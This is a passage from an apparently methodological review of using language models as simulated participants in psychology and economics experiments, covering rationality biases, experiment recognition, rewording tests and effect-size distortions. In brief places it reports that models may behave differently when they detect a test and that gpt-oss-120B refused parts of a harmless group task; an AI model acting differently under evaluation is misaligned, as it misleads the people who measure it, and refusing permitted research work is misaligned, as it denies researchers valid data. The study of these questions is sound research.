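GPT-3 exaggerated the human error and ChatGPT-4 eliminated it. ChatGPT-3.5's mistakes were mostly of a kind that people rarely make, so its 59 percent of correct answers, taken alone, could make it look like a better compromise than it was. The preprint by Hagendorff and Fabi gave slightly different figures.

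### Errors that appeared and then vanished

Across the ten models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, the rate of the human error rose and then fell. The earliest models gave the tempting answer less than 5 percent of the time because they seldom understood the question. GPT-1, for example, answered one puzzle with "a lot". The rate rose to 21 percent in a mid-sized GPT-3 and to between 70 and 90 percent in the largest GPT-3 models, then fell to 15 and 0 percent in the two ChatGPT models. OpenAI's models thus went from making the error too often to making it too rarely, and none of the ten came near the human rate of 55 percent.

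ChatGPT usually wrote out its working, so Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether this explained the improvement. They told the models to answer as briefly as possible, without explanation. ChatGPT-4's correct answers fell only from 95 to 88 percent and ChatGPT-3.5's hardly changed, so most of the improvement remained without visible reasoning. Prompting GPT-3 to reason did not make its answers human-like. When it was told to use algebra, its tempting answers fell from 80 to 29 percent, but its other wrong answers rose from 15 to 43 percent, about six times the human rate.

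At about the same time, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, found that simulated people were too accurate at a task that takes hardly any reasoning. They simulated participants who differed only in title and surname, such as "Ms. Olson", and put them through versions of four classic experiments. The largest model best reproduced the human findings in three of these, which tested whether people accept an offer of money, how they judge confusing sentences and whether they obey an experimenter.

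The remaining experiment asked for numerical estimates of obscure facts. People's guesses vary widely, but the average or median of a large group is often close to the truth, an effect known as the wisdom of crowds. With recent models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, most simulated participants gave the exact answer, such as 660 degrees Celsius for the melting point of aluminum. Aher and colleagues called this a hyper-accuracy distortion. A researcher who compared only the medians of the human and simulated groups could easily miss it, since the human median may also be close to 660.

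Older GPT models did not show the distortion, so Aher and colleagues suspected that it comes from the training that makes newer models more truthful. They did not test that explanation separately. They also asked GPT-4 for a short story about a five-year-old who wonders how long it would take to get to the moon. The girl divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour, using her fingers and toes, and arrives at 3,982 hours, or 166 days. She knows more and is better at arithmetic than a real five-year-old would be.

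### Predicting and simulating choices between gambles

Liu and colleagues ran the check on a much larger scale, using choices between gambles. Their human data came from choices13k, a public dataset of 13,006 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. A typical problem offers a choice between a certain $5 and a 50% chance of $10. They excluded problems that hid the probabilities or gave participants no feedback, which left 9,831.

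Psychologists have found that people depart from expected value in a regular pattern. They tend to take risks for a small chance of a gain, but play safe when the chance is moderate or large. When facing losses, they tend to play safe if the loss is unlikely and gamble if it is likely.

The experimenters asked for these choices in three ways. In one prompt, a person faces two gambling machines and the model predicts which one the person picks. In another, the model predicts what percentage of a group will pick each. The third addresses the model as "you" and has it choose for itself, which is closest to how researchers usually simulate a participant. Predicting and simulating could well give different results, because a model might have learned that most people take the certain $5 and still pick the gamble when it makes the choice.

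Liu and colleagues gave the model each prompt in two versions, one requiring an immediate answer and one telling it to think step by step first. Across problems, they correlated the share of people who chose a machine with the share of the model's answers that named it. They also correlated the model's answers with a rule that always picks the higher expected value. People's choices correlated at 0.48 with that rule.

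| Model and prompt | Predicting: match with people | Simulating: match with people | Predicting: match with expected value | Simulating: match with expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, immediate | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3-70B, step by step | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, immediate | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, step by step | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
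| GPT-4o, immediate | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Predicting and simulating gave nearly the same results, so these models did not seem to have an accurate picture of human choice that went unused when they simulated the participant. Step-by-step reasoning made a much bigger difference, raising GPT-4o's correlation with expected value from well below the human figure to about twice that figure.

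It also raised the correlation with people, which might seem to recommend it. But the average squared difference between the model's shares and the human shares got worse for most models. For GPT-4-Turbo's predictions it rose from 0.137 to 0.160, and for Llama-3-70B's from 0.114 to 0.163. When Liu and colleagues repeated 1,000 of the problems with step-by-step reasoning, each model made the same choice every time. So the models got better at picking the more popular machine, but they no longer represented the people who chose the other one. (GPT-4o's error fell, but Liu and colleagues had collected only one immediate answer per problem from it, so its shares were all or nothing from the start.)

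The all-or-nothing answers also exaggerate the contrast between 0.94 and 0.48. Suppose a majority of people always chose the option with the higher expected value, with majorities spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent. Their correlation with the rule would be about 0.87, not 1, because the rule doesn't distinguish narrow majorities from large ones. The human figure is still far below 0.87, so people do depart from expected value, but a fair comparison would show a somewhat smaller gap.

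The immediate answers were less rational, but not especially like people's. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of human choice to GPT-4-Turbo's immediate predictions. The best-fitting theory, which mixes several ways of weighing probabilities, also fits people best, but with different settings. People sometimes treat small probabilities as larger than they are, while GPT-4-Turbo's answers fitted a chooser who usually takes probabilities at face value and occasionally ignores them. A researcher who switches off step-by-step reasoning to get more human answers may therefore just get a different kind of error.

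With step-by-step reasoning, asking for percentages cut the squared error from about 0.16, when the models predicted one person at a time, to 0.120 for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.128 for GPT-4o. Their correlation with people did not improve. Asking for percentages would therefore help a researcher who needs only the overall split, but not one who needs to simulate individual participants.

Adding an age and gender to the prompt hardly helped. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions for six such profiles had correlations of 0.96 to 0.97 with expected value and 0.53 to 0.55 with people's choices. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to predict what a monkey would choose, the correlation with expected value fell to 0.87 and the correlation with people's choices rose to 0.63. Presumably, the word "monkey" led the model to predict more mistakes.

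Two details of the prompts complicate these results. Every prompt gave the chooser's goal as maximizing the dollars received, which pushes a model towards expected value. The prompts also included a bonus rule. The participant would receive 10 percent of the outcome, or nothing if the outcome was negative, so a large loss was no worse for the participant than an outcome of zero. A coin flip between winning and losing $20 has an expected value of zero, less than a certain $5, but its average bonus is $1, compared with 50 cents for the certain $5. Some human choices that look irrational in problems with losses may therefore have been sensible, and a model that follows expected value in those problems isn't maximizing the bonus.

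All the models date from 2024 or earlier. The Stanford results with Claude Opus 5.5 suggest the problem persists, though economic games test a different kind of choice.

### Interpreting other people's choices

In their other experiment, Liu and colleagues asked models to infer what a person likes from what that person chose. They adapted a 2017 study by the psychologist Alan Jern and colleagues, in which participants saw 47 choices between bags of colored candy and ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested the chooser liked a particular color.

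Suppose someone takes a bag with one black candy and leaves a bag with one red and one blue. This suggests a stronger liking for black than choosing it over a single red candy would. The standard rational model makes the same judgment in two steps. It first assumes that people usually, but not always, choose what they value more. If *U* is the total value of a bag, the probability of choosing bag *j* is

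exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*U*ₖ),

where the sum runs over all the available bags. Bayes' rule then makes each possible liking more or less plausible according to how well it predicts the observed choice.

Suppose the other candies are worth 1 each, and black is worth either 1 or 3. The probability of choosing black over two other candies is 0.27 if black is worth 1 and 0.73 if it is worth 3. Seeing that choice therefore multiplies the odds that black is worth 3 rather than 1 by 2.7. With only one candy in the other bag, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.88, so the factor is 1.8.

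Jern and colleagues found that people's rankings correlated at 0.98 with the rational model's. Liu and colleagues had language models compare every pair of the 47 choices, shuffling the colors and the order so that remembering the original study would help little. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's. When electric shocks replaced the candy, the correlation was 0.87, still higher than GPT-4o's best correlation with a rational model, 0.74.

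GPT-4o was much better at interpreting choices as people do than at choosing as people do. Liu and colleagues connect this with people's known tendency to expect others to be more rational than they are. They cite a 2006 study in which participants predicted that other people's choices would be closer to risk-neutral than they were. People's writing contains these expectations. Writers give reasons for what someone did, and editors remove mistakes before publication. A model trained on this text may learn how people expect one another to act instead of how they act.

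In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 rated careful thought above intuition by about as much as people did, with average ratings within 0.62 and 0.44 points of the human ones on an 11-point scale. Yet many people who endorse careful thought still give the intuitive wrong answer, 10 cents, to the bat-and-ball problem. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, note that language models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns in their training text. If people write more often about good reasons than about careless choices, a model probably will too.

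A simpler explanation is that the model reasons well. Inferring a preference from a choice is a reasoning problem with a good solution, and people come close to it. A model that reasons well would therefore match people on that task and be more rational than them on the gambles, whatever it had learned about human expectations. In both experiments, stronger models and step-by-step reasoning generally brought the answers closer to the rational model, which fits this explanation. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need to ask people to predict others' choices in the same gambles. If the model had learned human expectations, its errors should resemble theirs. Liu and colleagues did not collect such predictions.

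Researchers shouldn't validate a simulation by asking readers whether it seems human, because readers who expect others to be rational may find an overly rational participant convincing.

### Evidence that larger models are more human

Some studies find the opposite trend, at least for some questions. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 questions from psychology to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024. Six questions were about preferences involving risk, uncertainty and time, and ten were about beliefs, such as whether a small sample is as reliable as a large one. They collected 100 answers to each question from each model and sorted them into rational, human-like and other, much as the check requires.

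In one preference question, the respondent has just received $1,000 and must choose between a certain $500 more and an even chance of another $1,000. In another, the respondent has received $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both questions offer the same final outcomes, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first question and gamble in the second, so the way the outcomes are described affects their choice.

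GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro reproduced that human pattern in all 100 runs. Gemini gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions, Claude to four and GPT-4 to three. But Gemini gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions, and Claude and GPT-4 each did so on eight. Newer models were 27 percentage points more likely than older ones to give human-like answers about preferences, and 41 points more likely to give rational answers about beliefs. Larger models were also less rational than smaller ones about preferences and more rational about beliefs.

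Another study found similar results on beliefs with a forecasting task. Models saw a series in which each value equals a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a random shock, and predicted what came next. People tend to expect such a series to persist more than it does. Smaller models made the same mistake. The largest ones were close to the correct persistence when forecasting one step ahead but overestimated it five steps ahead, where people's forecasts are also worse.

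Bini and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training on human feedback makes preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power make beliefs more accurate. The difference may also arise because developers can check the answers to belief questions, whereas often the only thing wrong with a preference is that it is inconsistent with another preference. Training that rewards correct answers would then do more to correct beliefs than preferences.

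These results count against any claim that models are too rational about everything, but they don't show that larger models make better simulated humans. The basic prompt did not ask the model to answer as a person. An answer also counted as human-like if it matched what most people choose, so a model could score 100 percent by always choosing the majority answer. On the pair of questions about $500, Llama 3 70B gave the rational pattern in all 100 runs and the other three large models never did, but no sample of people would be unanimous either way. The questions are also famous, so the models may have reproduced published results.

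The prompts may help explain why Bini and colleagues found human-like choices about risk where Liu and colleagues found rational ones. Bini and colleagues required the model to state its choice before its explanation, so it could not work out the answer in writing first. Liu and colleagues' models were also not especially rational when they had to answer immediately. Across the NBER preference questions, answers that the models themselves labelled analytical were about 40 points more likely to be rational than those they labelled intuitive. Such labels are weak evidence of how a model arrived at an answer, but they also suggest that models choose more rationally when they reason first.

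Bini and colleagues also tried changing the prompt. Telling models to think of themselves as real-world retail investors made rational answers about preferences only 3.9 points less common and had no detectable effect on beliefs. For three questions about risk, the experimenters told the models to be rational investors, summarized the best-known human errors in choices about risk, and told the models to avoid those errors. Rational answers became 29 points less common than with the rational-investor instruction alone, and human-like answers became 20 points more common. Describing the errors seems to have made the models more likely to commit them.

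Moral judgments provide a different kind of contrary evidence. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models to imitate or advise on people's decisions in realistic dilemmas. Their first study compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In some of these, acting had an overall benefit but broke a moral rule. The models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more than people did, showing an exaggerated form of omission bias.

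A second study, with 474 people, found that most models, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no". The models' advice could reverse when the question changed from whether to do something to whether to refrain from it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that in the third study, which used everyday dilemmas, the models still showed both biases and the human participants showed neither.

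The preference for inaction looks like a caricature of a human bias, but the preference for "no" isn't one, since people didn't have it. Making the model less rational wouldn't bring it closer to people in either case. Cheung and colleagues also found that the models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. Park and colleagues found the reverse with Claude Opus 5.5, whose simulated players were too selfish. The models and tasks differ, so a researcher should check the direction of the error before trying to correct it.

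### Does the model lack a human correction?

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, offers a general explanation for the differences in economic games. It starts from the decision that standard game theory prescribes, *y*ₛ, and adds a correction, δ, for what people do differently:

*y*(human) = *y*ₛ + δ

*y*(model) = *y*ₛ

In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The classical solution is for the second player to accept any positive amount. People often reject offers below about 30 percent of the total, and δ is the difference between their behavior and the classical solution.

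Teo attributes δ to the limits of human thinking, which force people to rely on heuristics. A language model's training text contains worked solutions to well-known games. Teo argues that the model retrieves and recombines those solutions, so it isn't subject to the limits that produce δ in people. If this is right, models can replace participants only in situations where the human correction is small.

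Teo supports the proposal with a table of earlier studies, some of which fit it. In a game where players try to guess a fraction of the average guess, models come closer than people to the theoretical solution. Another study found that models with better reasoning move towards the theory in the ultimatum game. But the table also includes a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so the classical solution is never to cooperate. People cooperated 37 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 65 percent. Under Teo's equation, the model should have departed from the theory by about zero, but it departed further than people did. Models in the table also departed further from the theory than people did in the dictator game, by sharing more.

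Findings outside game theory raise further problems for the proposal. GPT-3 very probably had the solution to the bat-and-ball puzzle in its training text, yet it still gave the tempting answer to most of the rewritten versions. The models in Liu and colleagues' experiment came close to expected value only when they wrote out their reasoning, which looks more like calculating an answer than retrieving one. Bini and colleagues' models gave human-like answers about risk without being told to behave like people. Teo could reply that these were not strategic games, but the proposal itself uses prospect theory, the leading account of human choices about risk, as an example of a human correction.

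Teo argues that reasoning models have limits too, set by computing power and the length of text they can handle, which should produce errors unlike human ones. Teo also responds to the objection that a prompt can make a model act fair-minded or afraid of losses, arguing that the model is then retrieving examples of human behavior instead of thinking under human limits. That may be true, but someone running a simulation needs the right answers in the right proportions, and a model that retrieved them would be good enough. How the model produced them would matter mainly if retrieval failed on unfamiliar questions.

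Teo's proposal is theoretical and includes no new experiments. It suggests several tests of whether a model departs from theory in the way people do. Human-like departures should vary with the situation, tend in the direction psychology predicts, and depend on a player's earlier moves in a repeated game. Teo also predicts that people depart further from theory against a named opponent than against an anonymous group, by at least half a standard deviation, and that models will not show this difference.

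The easiest test to add to an ordinary check is to give the model the same game in at least five different wordings. Teo expects people's departures from rational play to stay about the same size across the wordings, while the departures of a model that is imitating text would change. If simulated players reject a 20 percent offer in one wording and accept it in another, their apparent sense of fairness probably comes from the wording.

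## Checking whether the model recognises the experiment

Simulated people may show a well-known bias at about the human rate for at least three reasons, so the match alone does not establish fidelity. The model may have the tendency itself, in which case it should also show the bias in an experiment that nobody has run yet. It may be reproducing published numbers from its training text. Or it may have learned how participants in this kind of experiment usually behave and be imitating them.

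In experiment recognition, a model identifies a known study, or gets its name from the prompt, and produces the study's famous result. Recall and acting out are both forms of this. Recognition might not matter to someone re-creating an old study, but few people need to simulate results they already have, and the effect may not appear in a new experiment. The Columbia twins, for instance, showed the default effect in a version of a well-known experiment but not in a new one.

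Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe the statistical side of the problem in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. A researcher compares a model with people on some scenarios and uses its average error there to estimate its error on other scenarios of the same kind. If the model trained on the tested scenarios and not on the others, the estimate is too low. Anthis and colleagues reviewed 53 comparisons of models with people, and only one tested the models on new scenarios.

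### Naming the study and changing its material

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) designed a test called PsyAgentBench to separate the explanations. The prompt either names the study or presents the same task as a routine exercise. The material is either the textbook version or an invented version with the same structure. Combining these choices gives four versions of each experiment.

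In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, for example, participants say which of several lines matches a reference line after other people in the room, who work for the experimenter, have all given the same wrong answer. In Bose's version, the model reads a transcript of their answers before giving its own. The invented material replaces the lines with strings of made-up symbols. Each explanation predicts a different pattern.

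| Explanation | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has the tendency | Effect | Effect | Effect | Effect |
| It recalls the published result | Effect, if it recognises the material | No effect | Effect | Little or no effect |
| It acts out the expected result | Effect, if it recognises the design | Effect, if it recognises the design | Effect | Effect |

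Bose ran the conformity experiment on three open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and the other experiments only on gpt-oss-120B. The human figures come from published studies, so no people answered the invented versions. These are gpt-oss-120B's results without a persona prompt.

| Experiment and measure | People | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented |
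|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: share of wrong answers that follow the group | about 37% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 39.2% |
| Framing: difference in choices of the sure option | about 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.619 | 0.787 |
| Anchoring: index of the anchor's influence | about 0.49 | 0 | 0.951 | 0 | 1.010 |
| Sunk cost: difference in decisions to continue | about 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Effects that appeared only with the name

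gpt-oss-120B never followed the group without the name, but with it the model did so in 83.3 percent of trials on the textbook lines. When it conformed, it gave the right answer in its explanation and then wrote that it was going along with the others, so it had not misjudged the lines. The two Llama models conformed in under 1 percent of trials with or without the name.

When the prompt included the name and used invented material, the model conformed 39.2 percent of the time, which is very close to the human rate. A researcher who ran only that version could have reported an excellent replication, even though the model never conformed when the prompt left out the name.

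Bose also ran every version with a sentence describing the participant as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony. With that sentence and the name, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2 percent of trials on the textbook lines and 3.8 percent on the symbols, which is the pattern expected from recall. Under the same conditions, gpt-oss-120B's conformity fell only from 96.7 to 85.8 percent, which Bose takes as a sign of something more general than recall. But without the persona sentence, it fell by more than half from the lines to the symbols, so the textbook material probably contributed there too. The models are also hard to compare because the Llama models made more mistakes on the symbols when they answered alone.

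In the framing experiment, participants choose between a sure outcome and a gamble, with the outcomes described as either lives saved or lives lost. As with the pair of questions about $500, people mostly take the sure option for gains and gamble for losses. Bose measures the effect as the share choosing the sure option in the gain version minus the share choosing it in the loss version. When the experiment wasn't named, gpt-oss-120B nearly always took the sure option in both versions. When it was named, the model took the sure option 99.4 percent of the time for gains and 37.5 percent for losses, a difference of 61.9 percentage points.

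The difference grew to 0.787 on invented, non-medical material. This rules out simple recall of the textbook percentages, which should have produced a larger effect on the textbook problem. But Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the increase may come from something peculiar to the invented one.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* and found that they, too, often chose the sure option in both versions. But three of Bini and colleagues' models reproduced the human reversal on the $500 questions even though nobody named the study. They may have recognised the famous wording, so leaving out the name doesn't guarantee that a model won't recognise the study.

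### What the name might be doing

Bose cautions that an effect that appears only when the experiment is named does not prove that the model recognises it. The model may recognise the Asch experiment and reproduce its result. But a model trained to follow instructions may instead treat the word "conformity" in "Asch conformity experiment" as a request to conform. A third possibility is evaluation awareness, in which a model behaves differently because it detects a test. The name would then matter mainly as a sign that the model is being tested.

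Giving the task a wrong name would help to separate these readings. If the prompt calls the conformity task an anchoring study and gpt-oss-120B still follows the group, the model is probably identifying the design for itself or reacting to the announcement of a test. If it stops conforming, its behaviour probably depends on which name it is given. It would also help to describe the study in detail without naming it. Bose proposes both tests but has not run them.

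The other experiments already rule out the simplest version of the instruction account, in which the model produces whatever effect the prompt names. Naming sunk cost did not produce a sunk-cost effect, and naming anchoring did not make the model anchor on facts it could recall.

Including the name makes the simulation less like the original experiment, because Asch's participants did not know that the study was about conformity. A person who did know would probably resist the group more. So the named versions are useful for diagnosis, but a researcher who wants to estimate how people behave should leave the name out.

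### When the invented material changes the problem

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. A common index of anchoring is the difference between estimates made after seeing a high number and a low number, divided by the difference between those two numbers. If people estimate 189 after seeing 200, and 140 after seeing 100, the index is 49/100, or 0.49. An index of 0 means the numbers had no influence, and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the numbers did.

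gpt-oss-120B answered the general-knowledge questions correctly, so its median index was exactly zero in every condition. On invented quantities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model roughly repeated the number in the prompt. The name made little difference.

For an invented quantity, the number in the prompt was the only information available, so using it as the estimate may be sensible, as Bose points out. People usually know a little about the quantity and combine that knowledge with the anchor. Neither version gave the model a question it knew only a little about, so the results don't show that it is unbiased on familiar questions and extremely biased on new ones. A better test would use questions on which the model has partial knowledge.

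Invented material is meant to remove the model's memory of the experiment, but in the anchoring task it also removed the model's knowledge of the answer. In any task, if the result changes between textbook and invented material, either loss could be the cause.

The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue with a failing project because of what one has already spent on it. Bose found no such effect in nine of twelve conditions, including those with personas, and differences of less than two percentage points in the other three. The published human figure is about 35 points. The model was clearly more rational than the published participants, but the comparison may be unfair because Bose told the model that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective. People might also abandon the project after reading that, but there is no way to tell without human answers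 to the same text.

### Refusals and other missing answers

The remaining experiment divides participants into groups on trivial grounds and has them share out points between the groups. People tend to favor their own group. In the textbook version, one group prefers the painter Klee and the other prefers Kandinsky. In the invented version, a coin flip assigns people to groups with nonsense names.

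gpt-oss-120B often refused to take part. Without a persona, it declined 14.4 percent of the textbook trials when the study was not named and 23.8 percent when it was. But for the coin-flip groups, naming the study reduced refusals from 19.4 to 10.0 percent. Bose suggests that the name may have made it clearer that the fictional task was a harmless exercise.

The remaining answers showed some favoritism, but each version had lost a different share of its trials, and perhaps different kinds of trials. Comparing the four averages would therefore mix the size of the bias with the effect of the refusals. Bose nearly missed the problem because the software searched for refusals containing straight apostrophes. The model wrote curly ones, so the software counted the refusals as badly formatted answers.

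Adding a persona, whether agreeable or disagreeable, reduced refusals to under 5 percent. But the disagreeable persona also reduced favoritism in the named versions to about 0.08, from over 0.2 on the textbook material. Anthis and colleagues warn that prompting a model to get around its refusals can also change what the researcher is trying to measure.

Bose set aside two further experiments because their results could not be interpreted. In one, a colleague either did or didn't do the participant a favor before asking for help. The agreeable persona always helped and the disagreeable one almost never did, so the favor made no difference. The other tested whether people overestimate how many others share their preferences. The "others" were repeated answers from the same model, which agreed with one another far more than people do. This lack of variety made the model seem to *underestimate*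 agreement by 3.8 to 18.5 points.

### Asking the model to name the study

A more direct check is to show a model the materials and ask where they come from. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CogGym* for 175 experiments from 59 papers. They gave the model the instructions, the questions and up to 40 example trials, with identifying details removed. They asked it for the paper's title, authors and year, any formal model the paper tested, and its confidence in the answer. They gave it no search tools and told it to say when it didn't know instead of inventing a citation.

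To score the titles, they count the single-character changes needed to turn the model's title into the real one, divide by the length of the longer title, and subtract the result from 1. An identical title scores 1. The score is easy to automate, but a model that answers "Asch's conformity study" could score badly despite having recognised the experiment, so somebody should also read the answers. The question should come after the experiment or in a separate conversation, because asking it beforehand would reveal to the model that it was in a known study.

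Recognition does not necessarily explain a successful replication. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, compared recognition with performance in two famous experiments. They scored performance by the probability that the human and simulated data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. In the simplest form, if the human data give the effect a probability of *h* and the simulated data give it *s*, the score is

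*hs* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *s*).

With *h* at 0.99 and *s* at 0.13, for example, the score is about 0.14, which means strong disagreement.

One of the experiments, by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, showed that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful. DeepSeek V3.2 named the source in every run and gpt-oss-120B in 5 percent of runs, yet both scored above 0.99. The other experiment was the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. DeepSeek identified it 95 percent of the time and gpt-oss-120B 65 percent, but they scored only 0.293 and 0.353.

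Liu, Shang and colleagues conclude that recognition is neither necessary nor sufficient for reproducing a result. That seems right if recognition means naming the source. But a model can know what usually happens in a type of experiment without being able to cite a study, so its failure to name one doesn't show that its answers are unaffected by what it has read. It can also cite a study without remembering how much money people returned. Two experiments are too few to estimate how often recognition helps. Asking a model to name the study is most useful for finding studies that need further checks.

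### Rewriting the questions

The same team rewrote both experiments in two ways, once by paraphrasing the text and once by replacing the names of people and places with general descriptions. Across four models, the average score on Knobe's experiment fell from 0.968 to 0.924 after paraphrasing and to 0.916 after removing names. The trust game's score, initially 0.352, changed by about 0.03 at most. So the models did not depend much on the exact wording. They could still have recognised the design, since the rewriting kept the numbers, the answer options and the structure.

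Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, did the reverse, changing the meaning while keeping most of the words. They started from a 2023 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's, and slightly reworded 30 of those scenarios. A man who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". A campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to release rightfully convicted prisoners.

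The researchers randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the altered scenarios on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets, including Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on answers from psychology experiments.

| Who rated | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, altered | Average change in rating |
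|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

The models matched people almost perfectly on the original scenarios and much less well on the altered ones. People's average rating of the prisoner campaign fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.81. The model also rated the shave almost as harshly as the humiliation. The instructions told both people and models that strange words were not errors.

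Human disagreement does not explain the lower correlations on the altered scenarios. People did disagree more about these scenarios, some of which were very odd (one involved an "elderly mosquito"), but with nearly 190 people in each group, sampling error in an average rating was only about 0.16 points. The models might have been recalling known scenarios, or they might simply have missed the changes in wording. Either would make a high correlation on published scenarios a poor guide to new ones. All four models are old, and a current model may well detect small changes in wording, such as the difference between "shaming" and "shaving".

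The two kinds of rewriting are most informative together. A paraphrase should leave the model's answers about the same, while a change of meaning should change them as much as it changes people's answers. A model that recognises the experiment and answers from memory can pass the paraphrase test but fail the change-of-meaning test.

### Reproducing the effect at the wrong size

The best-known evidence in favor of simulated participants is a large replication by Cui, Li and Zhou (2025), which repeated 156 randomly selected psychology and management experiments with language models in place of human participants. Hoq and Weninger (2026) report in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* that GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects, but only 46 to 63 percent of the interactions, where the effect of one change depends on another.

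The simulated effects were larger on average than the human ones. Hullman and colleagues add that, depending on the model, up to 83 percent of the effects that were not statistically significant in people were significant in the simulation. On socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, the replication rate for main effects fell from 77 to 42 percent.

A lack of variety among the simulated people could produce many of these false positives. The usual test for a difference between two groups of *n* people calculates

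*t* = *d* × √(*n*/2),

where *d* is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within them. Values of *t* above about 2 count as significant. Suppose two groups of 100 differ by 0.1 on a seven-point scale. If the standard deviation is 1.5, as it might be for people, *d* is 0.07 and *t* is 0.47, nowhere near significant. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 0.3, the same difference gives a *d* of 0.33 and a *t* of 2.36.

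The false positives are also hard to explain by recall alone, because a model that had memorised the published results should reproduce the null results too. The model may instead have produced the effect each experiment was designed to detect. Some of the original studies may also have missed real effects because they had too few participants. The overall replication rates are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

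Other work suggests that the replication rate depends heavily on the experiments and models. Liu, Shang and colleagues compared simulated and human results for twelve classic studies. Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Even when the direction was right, 54 percent of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the human size, and overestimates were more common than underestimates. These experiments are famous, so the models' training data probably described many of them, but the models still did not reproduce them reliably.

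Simulations don't always exaggerate human effects. Hoq and Weninger simulated an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, some with an AI-generated credibility label. GPT-5.2 and a small Llama model both got the direction of the label's effect right, but only GPT-5.2 came close to its size in humans. The label explained about 0.3 percent of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2 percent in GPT-5.2's and 16.8 percent in the Llama model's.

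### How to read the results of one's own test

A researcher can run the four versions of an experiment before relying on a simulation. Human answers to the unnamed, invented version are worth collecting too, because if people don't show the effect in that version, the model shouldn't either.

| Pattern | Most likely reading | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| The effect appears in all four versions | The model has the tendency, or recognises the design without its name | Compare its size with people's on several new scenarios |
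| It appears on textbook material and disappears on invented material | Recall of the study | Check that the model understood the invented task |
| It appears only when the prompt names the study | Acting out the result, or following the name as an instruction | Use a wrong name, and a description without a name |
| It appears only on invented material | The model knew the answers to the textbook questions | Use questions on which it has partial knowledge |
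| It appears nowhere | The model lacks the bias, or the text gives away the normative answer | Ask people the same questions |
| Refusals differ between versions | The remaining answers are not comparable | Report refusals separately, and try a less sensitive task |

Real results are often mixed, because a model may recall part of an effect and act out the rest, as gpt-oss-120B perhaps did with conformity. The size of the effect in each of the four versions therefore matters, as well as whether it appears. The size of the effect in humans matters too, because a tendency that appears in every version at five times the human strength is still a caricature of human behaviour.

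Adding scenarios is usually more useful than adding runs. When Wu and colleagues increased one model's runs from 5 to 50, its match with people hardly changed. Repeated runs show how a model answers a particular question, but not whether the result depends on that question.

Hullman and colleagues describe a way to choose the scenarios. The researcher lists every version of interest, such as all combinations of stakes and numbers of players in a game, and picks some at random for people to answer. The researcher then uses part of this sample to adjust the prompt and the rest to measure the error. The measured error is a fair estimate for the whole list, even if the model has memorised some versions, but it does not extend to experiments outside the list. For those, the researcher needs studies that appeared after the model's training ended, or a model whose training text they can inspect.

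## Isolating the effect of what a model has read about biases

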